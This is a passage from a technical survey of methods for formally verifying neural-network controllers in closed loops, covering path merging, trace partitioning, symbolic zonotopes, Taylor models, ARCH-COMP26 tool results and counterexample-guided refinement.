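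The search should run the program's own code for each move instead of a rewritten model, because small differences in the crash check change the answer. For example, Gros and colleagues found that earlier models of the game used only the horizontal speed to choose how many points to check along a move. If a vehicle moved one cell sideways and three cells forward, those models would check only the end of the move, so the vehicle could jump over a wall. Gros and colleagues use the larger of the horizontal and vertical speeds instead.

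Once the search has listed all states and the possible moves between them, it can work out the true colour of every start cell by counting backwards from the last round. Let Cₖ(s) mean that a vehicle in state s may crash within the next k rounds:

- C₀(s) is false for every state that is not a crash.
- Cₖ(s) is true if some possible move from s ends in a crash, or in a state t that is not a goal and for which Cₖ₋₁(t) is true.

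A start cell is truly red if C₅₀ is true for it. A similar rule, starting from "not yet at a goal" instead of "crashed", finds the cells from which the vehicle may fail to reach a goal. Comparing these colours with the published maps would give the exact number of false alarms. It would also test the analyser, since a crash from a cell marked green would reveal an error in the implementation.

To compare timings, both methods should run on the same machine, along with a path enumeration that stops after a fixed time. State enumeration is likely to be faster at the original grid size, so the comparison should continue on finer grids to find the size at which it stops being faster.

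Christakis and colleagues started every analysis from a single cell, so they did not test how well the method handles a large set of starting states, which is where enumeration has the most trouble. A fuller evaluation should also analyze a whole block of start cells at once.

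## When should paths be merged, and when kept apart?

Analysing a whole block of start cells, or a single cell with disturbances, requires following many paths together. When two paths lead to different abstract states, the analyser can either join the states or keep them separate. Suppose a vehicle moves along a straight track with an obstacle at position 5, and one path leaves the vehicle in [0, 1] while another leaves it in [9, 10]. The join is [0, 10], which contains the obstacle, so the analyser raises a false alarm. If it keeps the two intervals separate, it can prove both paths safe, because neither interval contains the obstacle.

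Keeping paths apart takes computing time. If each piece leads to two new ones in every round and the analyser never merges any, the analysis becomes path enumeration again, with intervals instead of single states. An analyser that merges everything at the end of each round has just one piece to follow, however long the run. The basic method in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues works this way.

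Some merges lose no precision. Joining [0, 1] and [1, 2] gives [0, 2], which contains exactly the positions in the two intervals. Joining [0, 1] and [2, 3] gives [0, 3], which adds the positions between 1 and 2. The added positions are harmless at this step if the only obstacle is at 5, but the analyser must also work out where the vehicle could go from them. Exact joins are rarer with several variables. If neither box contains the other, their join is exact only if they differ in a single variable and their intervals for that variable touch or overlap.

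Merging doesn't always save work either. Leaving the obstacle aside, suppose the network moves the vehicle one unit to the left if its position is below 5, and one unit to the right otherwise. Without merging, [0, 1] moves left to [−1, 0], and [9, 10] moves right to [10, 11]. In the merged interval [0, 10], both moves are possible, and if the analyser applies each move to the whole interval, it gets [−1, 9] and [1, 11]. The merge saves one network analysis but still leads to two pieces, each 10 units wide instead of 1.

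### Limiting the number of pieces

Intervals and polyhedra are convex, meaning they have no gaps or dents. In *Static Analysis in Disjunctive Numerical Domains*, Sankaranarayanan, Ivancic and colleagues write that convexity keeps the analysis tractable but makes it fail in many common cases. Disjunctive domains, such as Boxes, avoid these failures but can require exponentially more computation. One compromise is to cap the number of pieces in a disjunctive domain and merge some of them when there are more.

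The analyser then has to decide which pieces to merge. Suppose it can keep at most two pieces and has [0, 1], [2, 3] and [9, 10]. If there is an obstacle at 5, it should merge the first two, because merging the last two would give [2, 10] and cause a false alarm. A rule that always merges the closest pair makes the right choice here. But if the obstacle is at 1.5, that rule gives [0, 3] and causes a false alarm, so the analyser should merge [2, 3] and [9, 10] instead. Choosing by distance alone is therefore unreliable, because it ignores where the obstacles are.

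A cap also does not guarantee that the analysis of an unbounded loop will end, because the remaining pieces can keep growing. Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella solved this by building two widening operators for finite collections of pieces from an existing one for single pieces.

The same choice arises at each uncertain ReLU inside the network. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is that the second output is always larger than the first. The difference between them is

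4.2 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) − 0.1·(3x₂ + 1),

which is never below 0.1, so the claim is true. Their zonotope analysis treats the two cases of the ReLU separately and then joins them into one zonotope. This zonotope contains a point where both outputs are 1.2, so the proof fails. With a cap of two zonotopes, the analysis can keep the cases apart, and the proof succeeds.

However, the newer zonotope rule with sloping lines needs only one zonotope here. It replaces the ReLU with 0.5(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 0.5 + 0.5ε, where ε lies between −1 and 1. The difference becomes 2.1 − x₁ + 2.7x₂ − ε, which is at least 0.1. So a better description of the merged set can sometimes remove a false alarm without using more pieces.

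Charon, a tool by Anderson and colleagues, makes these choices with a policy trained on example problems. For each proof attempt, the policy selects the abstract domain, including the number of pieces. If the attempt fails, the policy also selects where to split the inputs. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmarks as the verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon also searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, so these ratios do not show how much the learned policy contributed. The benchmarks were robustness problems for image classifiers, each involving a single network call.

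### Merging only paths with the same history

*Trace partitioning* decides which paths to merge by looking at how they got there. The analyser picks some piece of a path's history, such as which branch it took at a certain if-statement, and merges only paths that agree on it. Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain*, explain it with this program:

```
if (x < 0)  sgn = -1;
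else        sgn = 1;
y = x / sgn;
```

An ordinary interval analysis joins the branches before the last line, gets [−1, 1] for sgn, and warns of a division by zero. With trace partitioning, the analyser keeps one abstract state for each branch, finds that neither allows sgn to be 0, and merges them after the division. This adds very little work, because the analyser processes only one line twice.

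Rival and Mauborgne's version can group paths by branch, and also by the number of times they went round a loop, the value of a variable at a certain point, or the function they called. A first pass over the program marks where to separate paths and where to merge them again. The analyser can ignore a mark if following it would take too much computation, for example if the variable has more than about 1,000 possible values.

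In Racetrack, an analyser could group paths by their latest acceleration. It would analyse the move and the collision check separately for each of the nine accelerations and then merge the results, so there would never be more than nine pieces. But if the merged positions lie on both sides of a wall, the next round also starts from positions inside the wall, which can cause the false alarm again.

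The idea of grouping paths by history is older. Handjieva and Tzolovski proposed a version in 1998 that never merged the groups again, so its cost grew exponentially with the number of branches and loops. Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers*, gave automatic procedures for choosing the groups and built them into Astrée, an analyser that proves the absence of run-time errors in C programs. Rival and Mauborgne later measured the effect on embedded software. These are the results for the four largest programs:

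| Lines of code | Alarms with partitioning | Alarms without | Time with partitioning | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 (older program) | 0 | 750 | 47 min | 27 min |
| 70,000 (newer program) | 0 | 443 | 18 min | 15 min |
| 226,000 | 0 | 5,402 | 4 h 44 min | 10 h 21 min |
| 400,000 | 0 | 7,524 | 10 h 8 min | 9 h 29 min |

The analysis is sound and raised no alarms with partitioning, so every alarm in the third column is false. On two much smaller programs, partitioning did not change the number of alarms.

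The more precise analysis, with partitioning, took less than half as long on the 226,000-line program. It went through the main loop 51 times, compared with 282 without partitioning. Rival and Mauborgne suggest two reasons. Widening goes through more and more ranges when a variable doesn't settle within a small one, and a less precise abstract state can make both branches of an if-statement look possible when only one is. The second effect occurred in the vehicle example above, where the merged interval allowed moves in both directions.

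Partial partitioning was sometimes the worst option. When Rival and Mauborgne turned partitioning off only for if-statements, analyzing the largest program took about 52 hours and raised 5,542 alarms. They conclude that no rule can predict the speed of such an analysis.

Astrée keeps only some paths apart. In the largest program, it separated paths at 2,802 of 17,562 if-statements (16%), but at almost all inner loops. This never increased memory use by more than 20%, largely because Astrée soon merged the groups again. With all paths kept apart, the analysis could not complete even one iteration of the main loop. None of the programs called a neural network, so the experiment does not show how merging affects the precision of a network analysis.

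Later researchers have sought other ways to choose the groups automatically. *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses* (2022) uses combinations of branches that can't occur together. If a program tests x < 0 and later x > 5 without changing x, no path can pass both tests. The method keeps information from such impossible paths separate so that it doesn't affect the results for other paths. *Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (2024) uses a simpler rule and analyses the rest of the program separately for each branch of every if-statement. Applied strictly, this rule doubles the work with each successive if-statement, so it would not suit a controller that loops 50 times.

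### One box for each command

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) combines a cap with the latest command, a piece of history that matters in any controller. The paper's example is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Once a second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five commands: fly straight on, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. It uses five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the previous command determines which network runs next.

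The analysis works with *symbolic states*. Each one consists of a box and a single command. The box gives an interval for each variable of the *plant*, which is the physical system under control, in this case the two aircraft. For example, one symbolic state contains all situations where the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and flying almost straight towards the aircraft, while the current command is to fly straight on. In each one-second step, the analyser does the following for every symbolic state:

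1. It simulates the plant under the current command, using a sound method that encloses all possible movements in boxes. Some boxes cover the whole second, and a tighter one covers the situation at its end.
2. It selects the network that belongs to the current command and analyses it for the box at the start of the second. The command with the lowest score wins, so the bounds on the scores determine which commands are possible.
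3. It creates one new symbolic state for each possible command, combining that command with the box for the end of the second.

The boxes for the whole second are necessary because the aircraft could collide between two checks. A collision means coming within 500 feet of each other, so the collision zone is 1,000 feet across. The aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so if they approach head-on, the distance between them shrinks by 1,300 feet in a second, which is enough to enter and leave the zone between checks.

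The new symbolic states from step 3 all have the same box, because the new command takes effect only at the end of the second. In the next step, the aircraft turns differently under each command, so the boxes move apart.

If there are more than Γ symbolic states, the analyser merges the two with the same command whose boxes have the closest centres, replacing their boxes with the smallest box containing both. It repeats this until Γ symbolic states remain. It never merges symbolic states with different commands, because a symbolic state has only one command, which determines how the aircraft turns and which network runs next. If all P commands are possible, at least P symbolic states must remain, so Γ cannot be smaller than P.

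Clavière and colleagues chose the smallest possible cap, Γ = P = 5. When all five commands are possible, this leaves exactly one box for each, so the analysis separates paths by their latest command but not by anything earlier. When only two commands are possible, it can keep several boxes for each.

Besides ignoring where collisions occur, the rule for finding the closest boxes adds squared differences in position, measured in feet, to squared differences in heading, measured in radians. A heading difference of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, counts no more than a position difference of a tenth of a foot. Yet at 600 feet per second, it changes the intruder's position by about 60 feet within one second. The rule may therefore merge boxes whose aircraft are about to fly in clearly different directions. Scaling the variables by their effect on later positions might improve the rule with little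 extra computation.

### What the cap saves, and what it proved

If the analyser never joins symbolic states, one initial state can lead to up to 5^20, or about 10^14, sequences of commands over 20 steps with five possible commands. With joins, each step starts with at most Γ symbolic states and requires one network analysis for each, so 20 steps need at most 20Γ analyses, or 100 for Γ = 5. This limit grows linearly with the number of steps, so 40 steps would need at most 200.

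In the experiment, the intruder starts somewhere on a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet, the assumed range of the aircraft's sensors. Clavière and colleagues divided this circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the possible headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians. This gave 629 × 316 = 198,764 cells, and they enclosed each one in a box. They had to divide the circle because a single box around all of it would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. The cells are also independent, so a computer can analyse many in parallel.

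If the analysis could not prove a cell safe, it halved the box in both position coordinates and in heading, which gave eight smaller boxes. It could split each of these once more in the same way, for up to 64 boxes per cell. It proved 90.3% of the starting set safe, meaning that no collision occurs before the intruder leaves the sensor range. The computation took about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, or roughly five seconds per original cell.

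The proof uses a simplified model in which both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speeds, and the intruder never turns. Within that model, the other 9.7% may contain both false alarms and real dangers, and researchers later found collisions in ACAS Xu networks. Clavière and colleagues report results only for Γ = 5, so their results don't show how many of the failures come from merging. Rerunning the unproved cells with Γ = 10 would help answer this. It would at most double the number of network analyses, whereas splitting a box in half along three variables can multiply it by eight.

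### Splitting the starting set

ACAS Xu has no random disturbances in this model, so each exact starting state leads to only one path. The analysis finds several possible commands because it starts from a box of states or because its bounds are loose. Smaller starting boxes therefore reduce branching. In Racetrack, they can't eliminate branching, because random disturbances create new paths even from a single cell.

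A path's history includes its starting state, so splitting the starting set is a kind of trace partitioning. Singh and colleagues use this term for dividing a range of rotation angles. Unlike merging after each branch, splitting the starting set requires the analyser to process every piece from the first step to the last.

A uniform grid wastes effort where the problem is easy. In the ACAS Xu experiment, the hardest cases were intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. Each 500-foot stretch of the circle there took about 50,000 seconds, and the analysis proved around 75% safe. Other stretches took about 1,000 seconds or less each, and the analysis proved 85 to 100% safe. The circle has about 100 stretches, so 20 hard ones would account for nearly all of the 12 days. Clavière and colleagues suggest splitting a box only along the variable that most affects the system, instead of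 along three at once.

Sometimes the proof shows where a split is needed. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes this for the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to reach a goal on a hill. If the analysis finds that the car may still be in the same cell after one step, it cannot rule out that the car stays there forever. The method therefore divides such cells until the car must leave each one. Other cells can stay large, which limits the number of network analyses.

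If the cells are made ever finer, verification eventually exceeds what the computer can handle. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, using four grids. The three coarser grids produced apparent violations of the safety limits. The finest, with a spacing of 0.001 in each of the four variables, produced none in a million abstract states before the verifier reached its state limit. Each grid had its own trained controller, so some of the violations on the coarser grids may be real faults in those controllers.

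Another natural place to cut a box is where the network's command changes. Clavière and colleagues copy the whole box for every possible command, even if the network would give that command in only part of it. Suppose a vehicle is in [4, 6], and the network moves it two units left if it is below 5 and two units right otherwise. Copying the box gives [2, 4] and [6, 8]. Cutting it at 5 first also gives two pieces, [2, 3] and [7, 8], but these are exact apart from the boundary point.

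*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes MOSAIC, a tool that makes such cuts automatically. It uses branch and bound to halve a box repeatedly, down to a chosen precision, until the network either always or never chooses a given action in each part. It also stores the boxes it has visited, so when a new box overlaps an old one, it analyses the network only on the part not already covered.

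With several variables, the boundary between two actions usually runs diagonally or along a curve, so the boxes along it can become very small and numerous. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore sets a minimum size for each cut relative to the piece it divides. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which works backwards from a target to the states that could reach it, limits both the number of pieces and their smallest volume.

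An analyser can also save time by splitting a box without repeating the network analysis for each part, because linear bounds that hold for the whole box also hold for every part of it. For example, DeepPoly's upper bound for ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] is (x + 1)/2. On the part [−1, 0], this formula gives an upper bound of 0.5. A new analysis of that part would give the exact value, 0, but reusing the old formula takes almost no computation. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) uses this idea with two uniform grids, a coarse one for the network and a finer one for the movement of the plant.

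*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) combines this reuse with splits at any time during the run. Its algorithm simulates each box for part of a control step and estimates how wide the box will be at the end of the step. It goes back to the start of the step and divides the box only if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit. On one benchmark, its bounds were 33% more accurate than those of earlier partitioning methods, and it took a quarter of the time.

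## How does imprecision grow around the loop, and what limits it?

Splitting makes the sets smaller at the start, but they can still grow far too large later. This can happen even if the analyser never merges two paths and computes exact bounds on the output of every network call, because it can lose information about how the action depends on the state.

Suppose a state x starts in [−1, 1]. In each round the controller applies the action u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The network analysis correctly finds that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If the program analysis keeps only this interval for u, it gets [−1.5, 1.5] for x + u, because it allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 to occur together. But u is −0.5 when x is 1, and the next state is always 0.5x, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

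This *loss of dependency* also gave x − y the range [−1, 1] for two equal variables, but a loop repeats the error every round. The computed range grows by half each round, while the true range halves. After ten rounds, the computed range is about ±58 and the true range is about ±0.001, so a controller that steers the system to 0 appears to drive it away.

A better network verifier would not help, because [−0.5, 0.5] is already the exact range of u. Early closed-loop methods had this weakness. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, alternated between analyzing the network and analyzing the plant, passing only sets between the two. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) points out that, for linear plants, computing the state's and the network's contributions separately and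 then adding the two sets overestimates the result.

### Boxes around rotated sets

The analyser can also lose relations between two state variables. Suppose x and y both lie in [−1, 1], so the possible states form a square, and the system rotates this square by 45 degrees in every round. After one round the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The analyser then rotates that box, including the corners it has just added, and draws a new box around it. After eight rounds the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

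This is the *wrapping effect*, and it can hide a system's stability. If each round also shrinks the square by 20%, then after eight rounds the real set has 17% of its original width, while the box has grown to 2.7 times its original width.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the remedy for a series of linear steps, which is to multiply the matrices together first and draw a box only at the end. Eight rotations by 45 degrees multiply to a matrix that changes nothing, so the final box is exact. An analyser can apply the same idea to a neural network, even though the network is not a fixed matrix, by carrying formulas around the loop and computing intervals only when needed.

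### Symbolic zonotopes

Within a single network call, a zonotope already uses shared variables to record how neurons depend on each other. A *symbolic zonotope* keeps the same variables, here called symbols, when the analysis moves on to the plant and to the next round. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, store a symbolic zonotope as a centre, a matrix of coefficients and a list of which symbol belongs to each column. The list allows terms with the same symbol to cancel, even if they come from different parts of the loop.

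With a shared symbol, the first calculation goes as follows:

- The state is x = s₁, with s₁ between −1 and 1.
- The action is u = −0.5s₁.
- The next state is s₁ − 0.5s₁ = 0.5s₁.

After ten rounds the state is about 0.001s₁, with no added imprecision. The rotating square also picks up no imprecision. It starts as x = s₁ and y = s₂, and after two rotations it is x = −s₂ and y = s₁, so both variables are back in [−1, 1].

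The analyser encloses curved functions in the plant between two parallel lines, just as it does with uncertain ReLUs, and adds a new symbol for each gap. Trapiello and colleagues work through one round of a system whose next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The state x lies in [0, 1], which they write as 0.5 + 0.5s₁. The enclosures are:

- sin(x) = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄
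- u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂
- w = s₅

The next state is then 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, with a range of [−0.1, 0.8]. Converting the same three enclosures to intervals before combining them would give [−0.5, 1.2], almost twice as wide.

Symbols also help when the program uses one action several times. Suppose the controller holds its action u for two steps of the plant, and each step replaces x with −x + u. After two steps the action cancels and x returns to its starting value. If x and u both start in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3] after the second step, but the symbolic calculation gives [−1, 1]. An analyser can therefore divide the time between two network calls into many small steps without losing precision at each one.

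Every round of the loop adds symbols for uncertain ReLUs, curved functions and disturbances. The analyser limits the number of symbols, to 200 in the experiments. When there are more, it replaces the least important ones with fewer new symbols that cover their combined effect. This loses only the dependencies that matter least at that moment.

In one test, Trapiello and colleagues analysed TORA, a benchmark in which a rotating weight stabilises a cart on a spring. They covered 20 seconds of the system's behaviour in 20,000 steps, which took 1.5 seconds to compute. The network acts only once per second, so the 20,000 steps include only 20 network calls. The proof applies to a model with fixed time steps. With one-second steps instead of millisecond steps, the model itself becomes unstable and leaves the safe region after three seconds.

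The method failed on a double pendulum with a larger starting set because the errors accumulated. The formula for a later state still contains the symbols of the starting state, so their coefficients show which starting variable has the most influence on the violated limit. Trapiello and colleagues halved the starting set along that variable and repeated the analysis. The proof succeeded after 19 splits and took about five seconds in total. Halving all four variables twice would have produced 256 pieces instead of 20.

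### Curves instead of lines

The two parallel lines around a ReLU leave the largest gap when its input ranges about equally far on both sides of 0. For inputs in [−1, 1], the output may differ from the middle line by up to 1/4. A parabola fits the bend better. Trapiello and colleagues use

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.5z² + 0.5z + 1/16

on this range, with an error of at most 1/16. A *symbolic polynotope* is a symbolic zonotope that also allows powers and products of symbols, so it can store such formulas. It can describe curved sets as well. For example, x = s₁ and y = s₁² describe a piece of a parabola, which a zonotope could only enclose in a larger set.

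Polynomials require more computation. Squaring a formula multiplies every term by every other, so the number of terms grows quickly, and even finding the exact range of a polynomial can be hard. The analyser usually estimates the range instead, and limits either the highest power or the number of terms.

### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder. The polynomial approximates the system's state at a later time as a function of its starting state, and the remainder bounds the error. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from methods that only enclose the range of possible states, because a Taylor model also shows roughly which later state each starting state leads to.

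*Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018) converts a sigmoid network into a system of differential equations with switches between them. This is possible because the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Joining the network's equations to those of the plant lets a single reachability tool analyse the whole loop. However, every neuron adds a state variable, which makes the analysis slow, and the method does not work for ReLUs.

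Later tools pass the Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) applies each layer's affine step to the polynomial and the remainder, then replaces each activation function with a polynomial and enlarges the remainder to cover the error. For the plant, the analyser computes *flowpipes*, which are Taylor models that enclose all the states the system passes through during a short period. If a multiplication produces terms above a chosen degree, the analyser bounds them and adds the bounds to the remainder.

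In the first calculation, a Taylor model gives the exact result, because the polynomial after ten rounds is 0.5¹⁰ times the starting value. But the remainder is still an ordinary interval, so the links between errors are lost. Suppose the network outputs −0.5x only to within 0.1, and the analysis knows nothing more about the difference. These are the bounds after ten rounds:

| What the analysis keeps | u = −0.5x exactly | u within 0.1 of −0.5x |
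|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | ±58 | ±69 |
| Taylor model with a plain interval remainder | ±0.001 | ±11.3 |
| Shared symbols, also for the errors | ±0.001 | ±0.2 |

The last row gives the tightest possible bound, because a constant error of 0.1 can push the state to 0.2. With shared symbols, each old error halves in every round, as the state does. In the plain Taylor model, the remainder grows by 50% in every round, and once it dominates, the analysis is little better than interval analysis.

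Huang and colleagues therefore delay part of this calculation. Their *symbolic remainders* store an interval together with the matrices that still have to be applied to it. The method multiplies these matrices together before applying them to the interval, which limits the wrapping effect inside the network. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers rather than linearly, and the remainder becomes a plain interval again at the end of each network call.

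One test of POLAR used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose model has 12 state variables. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and acts every tenth of a second. POLAR bounded the drone's possible states over 50 network calls in 1,271 seconds. An earlier tool, Verisig 2.0, took more than five hours for the first three calls, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. NNV, which keeps only ranges, ran out of memory on the first call.

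In a version of this test with a smaller starting set, symbolic remainders made the final remainder of the drone's height about eight times narrower. They also cut the time from 352 to 287 seconds, because tighter sets made the later steps faster. The size of the starting set affected the time more. The analysis took 270 seconds with a starting set of up to 0.05 in each direction, 396 seconds with up to 0.2, and 1,271 seconds with up to 0.4. At 0.4, only the version with all of POLAR's improvements finished.

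### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which closely resemble polynotopes but divide their variables into dependent and independent factors. Dependent factors can appear in many terms, raised to powers and multiplied together, while each independent factor appears in a single term and usually covers an approximation error.

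In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) approximate each activation function with a parabola and add an independent factor for the error. They then stack the descriptions of the state and the action, using the same factors in both to keep the link between them, including between their errors. The plant analysis starts from the combined set and treats the action as an additional state variable that stays constant until the next network call.

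A single squaring can turn ten dependent terms into 65, so the analyser replaces small terms with independent ones after each layer. It can also use parabolas in the early layers and straight lines in the later ones, since straight lines do not multiply the number of terms.

For a TORA controller with ReLUs, CORA took 13 seconds, compared with 30 for Sherlock and 2,040 for JuliaReach. For a TORA controller with sigmoids, it took one second, compared with 83 for Verisig 2.0. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so differences between computers may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues later compared POLAR-Express, the successor of POLAR, with six other tools, including CORA, and found POLAR-Express the fastest and most precise. Because each team ranked its own tool first, these comparisons do not settle which representation is better.

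*Hybrid zonotopes* are an exact alternative. They add variables that can only be −1 or 1, which can record whether each ReLU is on or off. According to *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), a network with n ReLUs requires 4n continuous variables, n two-valued variables and 3n constraints. If every round adds its own copy of these variables, 50 rounds with 128 ReLUs each produce 6,400 on-off choices, the same number as in bounded model checking.

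### What closed-loop tools could do in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP event runs such tools on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one version. CORA used polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combined the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combined zonotopes with Taylor models. immrax used intervals and polytopes, and its results cover only six benchmark versions.

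These are the times for some of the proofs, in seconds:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA with ReLUs | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | not proved | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
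| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

No tool was best on every problem. CROWN-Reach verified the double pendulum by dividing the starting set into 225 boxes, while CORA could not verify it. On the quadrotor, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which needed 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

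The two navigation controllers perform the same task, but the designers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single states. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach needed 25 boxes for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. Training can therefore matter as much as the choice of verifier.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each also found real violations of the specifications for the airplane benchmark and the double pendulum's other controller.

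Two benchmarks remained open in their original form. One is CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart. The network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so an analysis must cover 500 calls, and at the end the state must stay within 0.001 of its target. CORA proved this only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original size. The other is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but it can be only part of the explanation, because CORA's computed set also grew explosively while the simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

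The tools proved and refuted essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas tools that analyse a single network call can sometimes handle millions of parameters.

A proof also depends on when the controller acts. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this assumption, the single pendulum violates its specification, although the other three tools proved it safe with fixed intervals.

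### What a C program still demands

All these methods work best on plants that follow smooth equations and controllers whose actions are continuous quantities, such as a force. A small change in the state then causes a small change in the action, and a line or a low-order polynomial can describe how the action depends on the state.

The shared symbol can fail to help when a controller chooses from a list of actions. Suppose the controller accelerates by 1 if x is negative and by −1 otherwise, and x lies in [−1, 1]. The action jumps by 2 at x = 0, so any continuous formula for it must allow an error of at least 1 there. That error already spans the full range of actions, [−1, 1], so the shared symbol adds no precision unless the analyser first cuts the set at x = 0.

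VerticalCAS, the ARCH-COMP benchmark most like Racetrack, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has nine possible advisories and nine networks, and like ACAS Xu, it selects the network based on the previous advisory. The pilot can then choose between up to three accelerations. This choice is nondeterministic, like the disturbance in Racetrack, and over ten steps it allows up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations.

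CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this kind of system, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed the pilot's choice in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closer together, and JuliaReach always used the middle one. With the choice fixed, each analysis took less than half a second. For three of the four initial climb rates, the tools found a violation, and one bad sequence is enough to show that the system is not safe for every sequence of pilot choices. For the fourth, they proved safety under both rules, but this does not prove safety for every sequence, because an acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now could lead to a better advisory later.

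Branches in ordinary program code also add imprecision. Wang and colleagues allow rules before and after the network call, each of which applies a formula when certain inequalities hold. These rules can express a lookup table, with one rule for each entry. The largest Racetrack map would need 2,250 rules. If a set of positions overlaps several cells, the analyser must intersect it with each cell's condition. The intersection of a Taylor model with such a condition is generally not a Taylor model, so the analyser has to enclose it in a new one and loses precision at every branch.

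Joining the pieces after the branch loses more precision, because two pieces may express the same variable with different formulas, and a joint description loses part of the link that the symbols were meant to preserve. Racetrack's whole-number variables cause a smaller problem. A zonotope treats them as real numbers, so it may include a speed of 0.5, which the vehicle can never have.

Neuro-aware program analysis already handles branches, arrays and early exits from the loop, but Boxes can record a relation between continuous variables only by using many small pieces. To analyse a C program that steers a continuous system, an analyser would need separate pieces for the discrete choices and shared symbols within each piece. It would also need rules for intersecting, joining and comparing these descriptions wherever the program branches or loops.

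## What does it mean when safety is not proved, and what can be done next?

When an analyser cannot prove a starting state safe, the state may be unsafe or the result may be a false alarm. A concrete failing run from that state shows that it is unsafe. Researchers call the search for such a run *falsification*.

A candidate failing run consists of a starting state and a value for every disturbance. The analyst checks it by replaying it in the real program with the real network, because candidates often come from a simplified model that can fail where the real program does not. If the run also fails in the replay, the program is unsafe. Failing to find such a run does not prove that the program is safe.

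Simple random simulation can save a lot of work. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tried to verify neural networks for 26 planning tasks. The verifier exceeded its 24-hour limit on 21 of them, but random runs exposed unsafe behaviour in 18 of those 21, so most of the computing time on those tasks went into trying to prove false claims.

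### Refining the abstraction

If simulation finds no failure, the analyst can make the abstraction more precise and try again. Making it more precise everywhere would soon take too much computation. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) adds detail only where an alarm turns out to be false. It divides the concrete states into groups and works like this:

```
conditions = a few simple ones
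repeat:
    group the states by which conditions they satisfy
    work out which groups can follow which
    if no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe group:
        return "safe"
    pick one such path
    if a real run follows this path:
        return "unsafe", together with the run
    add conditions that rule out the false path
```

A path through the groups is *spurious* if no real run follows it. This can happen even when each step is possible from some state in its group. A real run may enter a group at one state, while only a different state in that group leads to the danger.

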